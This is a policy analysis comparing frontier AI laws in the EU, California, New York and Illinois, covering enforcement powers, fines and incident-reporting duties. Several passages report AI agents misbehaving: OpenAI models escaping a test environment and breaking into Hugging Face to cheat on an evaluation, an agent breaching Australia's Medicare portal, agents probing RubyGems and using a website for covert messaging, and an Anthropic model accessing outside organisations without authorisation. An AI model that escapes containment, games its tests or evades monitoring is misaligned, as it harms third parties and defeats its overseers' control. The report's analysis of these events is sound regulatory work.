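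Governments can require more checks than there are qualified people to do. The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2021 but had too few approved bodies to certify every device. In 2023 it gave the makers of many older devices more time to comply, in some cases until the end of 2028, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals.

Frontier AI has far fewer products to check. A few qualified firms could handle the Illinois audits, because few developers need one each year. Evaluations under the Code require scarcer skills, because testers may have to understand virology or network security as well as AI, and developers want to hire many of the same people. Illinois, unlike the Code, makes no exception for a company that cannot find anyone qualified. A large developer that fails to get the audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

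## What regulators can do and what enforcement has shown

A large developer that skips its Illinois audit will pay a penalty only if an official finds out and acts. The EU created a specialist body, the AI Office, to find violations and act on them. California, New York and Illinois send most reports to existing agencies that handle wildfires, banks or nuclear plants, and rely on their attorneys general to sue.

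| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Seeks or imposes the main fines | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation |
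| Can test a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can restrict an unsafe model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties 2028 |

The €15 million figure matters only for smaller companies, because 3% of turnover is the larger amount once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. California could fine a company of that size at most about 0.01% of its annual revenue for one violation. Fines for several violations could add up, but it would take hundreds of violations to reach the EU maximum.

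The Illinois agency can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or for filing false information, according to METR.

### New specialists and experienced agencies

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began. By late September the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Epoch AI counted about eighteen models above the EU's compute threshold in May, which would mean about two specialists per model. If tens more models cross the threshold, there will be fewer than one per model. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists.

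Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. Until then, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that officials will act mostly on complaints instead of checking every company. No comparable figures are public for the staff who will handle frontier AI in the three states.

The state agencies have experience that the AI Office lacks. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a 24-hour warning centre. The Illinois agency oversees nuclear safety, so its staff know how to supervise a dangerous industry with few companies. But this experience doesn't prepare officials to judge whether a model's safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker.

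That gap matters less in US states than it would in the EU, because state officials seldom have to judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound. If a California case depended on that judgment, the attorney general would need outside experts.

The regulators also face different political pressures. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has to consider Europe's competitiveness and its relations with Washington. The New York Times reported that these concerns had slowed the Act's implementation, and that tight budgets and staffing had hampered enforcement. The three attorneys general are elected and can take a developer to court without waiting for their governor. But most of the largest developers are based in California, so its attorney general might hesitate to punish an important local industry.

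### The AI Office's powers, from a question to a fine

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the powers in force since 2 August 2026 are meant to escalate. Suppose the AI Office suspects that the laboratory behind the airline's chatbot has understated how well its new model can break into computer networks.

1. **Request documents.** Under Article 91, the office can demand the laboratory's test records and model report. Refusing is punishable in itself, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and so is an incomplete or misleading answer.
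2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents don't settle the question, Article 92 lets the office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the laboratory's programming interface or for deeper access, including source code. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation.
3. **Order measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the laboratory to comply with its duties. It can also require better safeguards if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The two sides may talk first, and the Commission can make any commitments the laboratory offers binding.
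4. **Restrict the model.** The same article covers limiting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it from the EU market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes this as a step for serious cases.
5. **Impose a fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores an order.

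The Commission can fine a company without reaching the fourth step. It must first tell the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a provider of an older model may not yet have broken any rule.

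The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential one for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, Gao reports. The software company could now complain directly to the office if the laboratory refused to give it the documents it needs. A complaint about the airline's use of the chatbot would usually go to a national market surveillance authority instead. These authorities can also request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

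### When a developer must report an incident

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since adopted laws that require it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines in days, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category the Act's definition doesn't mention.

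The US state laws use a narrower term, "critical safety incident", with four types:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

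| Harm | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the event meets the state definition | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, on the same condition | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, on the same condition | 72 hours, on the same condition |
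| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, on the same condition | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The period in Illinois is 72 hours, under section 15(c) of the state's act, which METR cites. Some summaries wrongly give it as 15 days, which is California's period.

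The condition in the table excludes many incidents. If an agent shut down a city's water supply for a day and caused $200 million of damage but no injuries, a developer that had signed the Code would have two days to report it. The state laws would probably not require a report unless the agent had deceived the developer.

These periods start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the secret messages that OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice in July, officials might still not have heard about them until the seventeenth day. Better internal monitoring could therefore save more time than a shorter legal deadline.

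Under the Code, the first report doesn't have to be complete. METR notes that a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events. Because developers may hesitate to file a report that can look like a confession, the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's reporting template gives the same assurance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

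### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure environment during an internal cybersecurity test. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on their evaluation.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, according to Gao. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether that report arrived before the blog post, so Benifei could still be right about the order of events.

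Whether the Act required the report is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and for that reason the New York Times described the Act's coverage of the breach as unclear. A company could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply to a model that escapes during testing. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The exclusion also wouldn't cover a model already on sale.

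*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that similar incidents in future may not be. The Code strengthens the case for reporting because OpenAI signed it and a break-in at another company fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth type of incident could apply. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. But OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw is a break-in, not deception, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same uncertainty will apply in New York and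 Illinois from January. The state laws don't clearly require developers to report an escape that harms another company but injures nobody, even though officials would want to know about such a warning.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

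None of the four frontier laws would clearly have got the news to the Australian government sooner. Under the EU's Act, a breach of Australian privacy law isn't a breach of EU law, and minor effects are unlikely to amount to serious harm to health or property. The Code's five-day deadline could apply if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but OpenAI would have had to tell the AI Office, not the Australian government. Under California's law, the duty to report would again depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk, and any report would have gone to the state's emergency services office.

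Ordinary privacy law doesn't fill the gap either. Australia requires an organisation that holds personal data to report a serious breach, but the organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The developer may be the only party that knows what its agent did. A duty to tell the affected organisation promptly would have addressed this case much better than a shorter deadline for telling a regulator elsewhere.

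### What has happened since enforcement began

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported at the time that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

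In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to OpenAI's intrusion and a similar case at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers were still disputing whether the Act applied.

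By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it was also asking about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society groups, some members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to use stronger measures if necessary, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their compute and test results.

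So far the Commission has publicly used only the first of its powers. It has announced no fine, no order to restrict a model and no compulsory evaluation. Four months is short for a case of this kind, so the lack of fines is only slight evidence that enforcement is weak. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is below the level he would like.

In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

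In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the company reported this to the Commission, but a later Euractiv article contradicts that. Euractiv says OpenAI formally reported only the most serious of the three incidents, and takes this as a sign that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

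A narrow reading may be lawful. Hennis himself doubts that the website episode met the Act's definition, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the site was dormant. The Code has a wider category for such cases, the "near miss". Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to revise their frameworks or model reports because of them. But they don't have to report each one to the AI Office, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

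Some of the pressure comes from private litigation. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the court granted the request, it would impose a restriction that no state agency can order under the frontier laws.

There is no public record of a penalty under California's SB 53. The law keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't tell how many developers have filed. The state's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries of the reports every year from 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have no enforcement results because their laws haven't taken effect.

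### Do companies' frameworks meet the rules?

It can be hard to settle whether a developer has followed its own framework. In the best-known allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. If a court accepted that reading, OpenAI would have complied with its framework. Developers with unclear frameworks may therefore be harder to punish than those with precise ones.

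Researchers have mostly graded frameworks against good practice rather than legal requirements. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

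A low score doesn't show that a company broke the law. SB 53 sets no minimum for a framework's content, so a framework that scores 8% could comply. The EU's Code is stricter, but its requirements still differ from the study's criteria.

Safety ratings of whole companies are further from a legal test. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, C+, and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) received a D or D−. The index covers matters the laws leave out, such as a company's plans for controlling superintelligence, and its grades reflect an expert panel's judgement.

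There is still no good public evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks. Outsiders can compare a published Californian framework with the ten topics in the statute, but not with the developer's internal test records. In the EU, the AI Office holds the model reports needed for such a check but hasn't published an assessment of whether the Code's signatories comply.

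## Whether the regimes are converging and how far each one reaches

A frontier developer can prepare much the same documents for California, New York and the EU. But their laws cover different models and harms, and most other countries place no binding duties on developers. Experts disagree about whether a rule in one market changes the models people use in others.

### Nine frameworks and four shared measures

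CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a transparency law proposed by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework (often with redactions) and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Eight also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights, and seven protect whistleblowers.

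The nine texts differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The EU's rules are broader than any state's on every point except which companies have duties.

The agreement is narrower than the number nine suggests. California's governor vetoed one of the bills, two others had not passed, and the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal are not laws. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, so their agreement with California is not independent evidence of convergence. CSIS also left out China, South Korea, Japan and the UK. China's pre-launch tests mainly concern content, and no Chinese law requires developers to publish a safety framework.

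The shared measures are also the ones that survived negotiation. CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban. The Seoul commitments include a pledge to withhold models with unacceptable risks, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was consistent with it. No authority could have forced Anthropic to hold the model back, and another company might have released it.

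### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Japan, the UK, Kenya and Peru. According to published estimates, no developer based in any of these 20 jurisdictions had trained a model above California's compute threshold.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions in four areas:

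- assessing systemic risks
- testing models and checking claims about them
- banning uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

If a complete search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. They used language models for much of the initial extraction, and a researcher checked each provision against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The final dataset contained 382 provisions from 101 documents.

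Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas according to the abstract, or fifteen according to the conclusion. Either way, most governments have addressed the same subjects. But only 22% of the provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

The detailed results list both the EU's rules and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as legally requiring developers to evaluate their models, although the overall finding names only the EU. Elsewhere, evaluation is mostly voluntary, and the company or agency that built or uses a system usually tests it itself. Most provisions name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a failure.

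Governments can also use the same term for very different rules. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control:

- Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates rules out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own initiative.
- The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down immediately.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.
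- Under the EU's Code, a developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

No two of these share a threshold, so a developer could not satisfy all four by passing one test.

Schwab and colleagues chose their sample for its range of regions and levels of influence, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. The sample lists France and Germany separately from the EU, although EU law binds both. The four areas and their definitions draw partly on the AI Act, which gives the EU an advantage in any comparison of coverage. The researchers usually made one record for each section of a document, so a government that divides its guidance into many short sections can appear more active than one that writes a single strong duty.

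A larger limitation is that the study examined texts, not what companies do. A Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding note on AI could lose its licence. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began identifying themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. The 22% figure therefore measures legal form and probably understates how much pressure companies feel.

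Prabhakar and colleagues compared eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China, and assessed official texts from a chosen sample. They argue that comparisons should cover all of a government's laws, guidance and institutions, not just its best-known law. This matters most for countries like Britain that rely on existing regulators.

### Did Europe export its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises her theory that companies often follow EU rules even in countries that don't require them, because they do not want to lose access to the EU's large market. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how this can change foreign law. A Guatemalan company that already meets EU rules to sell in Europe has a reason to lobby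 for the same rules at home, so that its local competitors bear the same costs.

The Brussels effect concerns what companies and governments do beyond the AI Act's direct legal reach. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. The nationality of the people affected does not matter, although *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the test as an effect on EU citizens.

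EU policymakers intended the Act as a global blueprint, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Few governments have followed it so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed AI laws resembling the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law. Chile's bill closely follows the EU's, but universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would also place demanding duties on developers, but none has passed.

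Governments that borrowed from the EU AI Act mostly took its list of high-risk uses. None in Schwab and colleagues' sample adopted its category of general-purpose models by name, though South Korea also has a separate tier based on compute. The Brussels effect therefore explains some general AI laws better than it explains frontier rules.

Companies' privacy documents also show little sign of it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model providers still use terms from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, but that only the French company Mistral refers to the AI Act. This is weak evidence about safety, because the study appeared three months after the Act's duties for model providers began, and a developer would describe its tests for dangerous capabilities in a safety framework, not a privacy policy.

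The frontier rules are also similar, according to CSIS, because the same people and companies helped shape all of them. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began leading one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the California Report. Many of the same civil society organisations contributed on both sides of the Atlantic, sometimes with money from the same philanthropists. The companies that commented were also largely the same, because so few can afford to build frontier models.

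The content of the US laws supports this explanation. The three state laws do not include the EU's lower compute threshold, its concern with manipulation and fundamental rights, or a regulator that can object to a company's risk assessment. One would expect at least one of these if American legislators had copied the EU. The state laws instead take their compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

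The measures that the American and European texts share are close to what the leading developers were already doing. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found considerable overlap between company frameworks and the Code's safety measures. A rule that matches existing practice is easier to pass, since companies have less reason to fight it. But legislators may have converged on these measures because a handful of companies could accept them, so agreement between the texts is poor evidence that the measures are sufficient.

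Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, treats the Act as one approach among several that governments can learn from as they cooperate. This aim is more modest than setting a global standard. It would require evidence on which rules work, and the EU has been enforcing its rules for AI models for only four months.

Countries that adopt a foreign law can also import its weaknesses. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports concerns that EU rules may not suit developing countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce the law. For example, a copied duty to report incidents to a regulator achieves little if the regulator has no staff to read the reports.

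### One model in several markets

An EU rule protects people elsewhere if it leads a developer to change the model it sells everywhere, but much less if the developer only prepares extra documents for EU regulators.

Christoph, in an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues discuss, expects the EU's AI rules to lead mostly to extra documentation. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that collected and stored personal data, and keeping a weaker system for other markets would have cost more. An AI developer, however, can train one model, give European customers the full documentation and give everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changes to the model itself. EU officials would still have to specify the requirements early enough for developers to act on them.

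Iradukunda, writing in October 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about companies that signed the Code, and predicts that they will apply its safety measures worldwide. Iradukunda argues that the measures all apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and that customising a model for each market is expensive.

Each argument fits some of the Code's measures better than others:

| Measure | Could a developer limit it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
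|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model report | Yes | Little, unless the developer publishes them |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No, since the same results apply to every copy | The developer learns of the danger before selling the model anywhere |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Only by maintaining a second version | Users everywhere probably get the same refusals |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Yes, on its own service | Depends on whether the developer keeps them on |
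| Protection against theft | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy | Lowers the risk everywhere |
| Delayed release | Yes | None |

Iradukunda is therefore right about testing, refusal training and security, but developers can vary filters and release dates by country. Christoph is right about reports, though a developer that discovers a serious danger while preparing a report for the EU cannot easily ignore it when selling the model in Brazil.

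The Centre for the Governance of AI estimates that 11% of model releases reached the EU late or not at all. A delay affects only Europeans, but a model altered to satisfy European rules could affect everyone if its developer also sold it elsewhere. The estimate does not show how many developers altered a model for this reason, or whether they then sold the altered version outside the EU.

The EU can order a model off its own market, but it cannot decide whether a hospital in Kenya may use it. The US government has shown that a developer's home country can reach further. Its export controls of June 2026 cut off non-citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, whatever the law in their own countries.

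### Choices for states without a frontier developer

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues for governing deployment mainly on political grounds. He accepts that market rules can affect how foreign companies develop AI, since he thinks separate products for each market are impractical, and he calls the Code's safety chapter an effective tool. But he argues that if a rule became truly burdensome, a developer could ask the US administration to pressure Europe.

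He adds that this kind of regulation works best when officials can build it up quietly before politicians take an interest. The GDPR benefited from that, but AI is now too prominent for that to happen. He also doubts that the EU's rules achieve enough beyond California's SB 53 to justify the effort and the diplomatic strain.

Leicht thinks these states should prepare for the effects of AI instead. Criminals may target rich countries that have been slow to build defences against misuse. If AI replaces workers, much of the income could go to American laboratories that other governments cannot tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can still compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. In a later interview with Reed, Leicht proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for around $500 billion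 over four years. That would give them a developer to regulate, but few governments could contribute much of the money.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the jurisdictions they studied have already made the change Leicht recommends. Most provisions in those jurisdictions cover how public bodies buy and use AI, what online platforms carry, and which systems banks rely on. But Schwab and colleagues do not think such rules can replace duties on developers.

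Governments can influence developers without a frontier law. Japan's procurement guideline, for example, requires checks before a government system goes live and again after a major update to the model. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, but if several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a commercial reason to produce it. Governments could also give their testing institutes some power to act on what they find without an international agreement.

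This reply shows that Leicht's advice is close to what many governments already do, but it doesn't show that their rules work. His prediction about the EU is also untested. No fines or restrictions have been made public so far, so the EU's rules may not yet be burdensome enough to provoke the resistance he expects.

### The Council of Europe convention and the institute network

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Article 16 requires a framework for managing risks and impacts.

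The convention covers AI systems in general and does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the jurisdictions in the study negotiated or signed it, but this did not create a duty aimed at general-purpose models in any of them. Each state may also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address their risks in some other way. The convention could therefore strengthen the rights of someone treated unfairly by a public authority's AI system, but it adds very little to the regulation of frontier developers.

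Participation was also uneven. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the text; five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy. No African country took part, although Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

A treaty on frontier AI would have few national laws to build on. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in their sample, but only one concerned weapons of mass destruction and none concerned the ability to carry out cyberattacks. None specified how capable a model must be for the ban to apply.

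The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together governments' AI testing bodies. It can help small institutes use methods they could not afford to develop alone, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model or fix a fault.

Other countries could try to use the AI Office's powers. Suppose Kenyan officials learn that a frontier model helped someone break into a mobile payment company. Kenya belongs to the network and has promised, in its national strategy, a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it has not yet created one. If it created the channel and recorded incidents in the same categories as the EU's Code, it could send the evidence to Brussels. The AI Office could then investigate and require better safeguards. A safeguard trained into the model would probably protect Kenyans too, while an order restricting sales would apply only in the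 EU.

Iradukunda proposes this kind of arrangement but warns that the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda and choose the methods. Kenya would depend on a small office whose first responsibility is to the European market.
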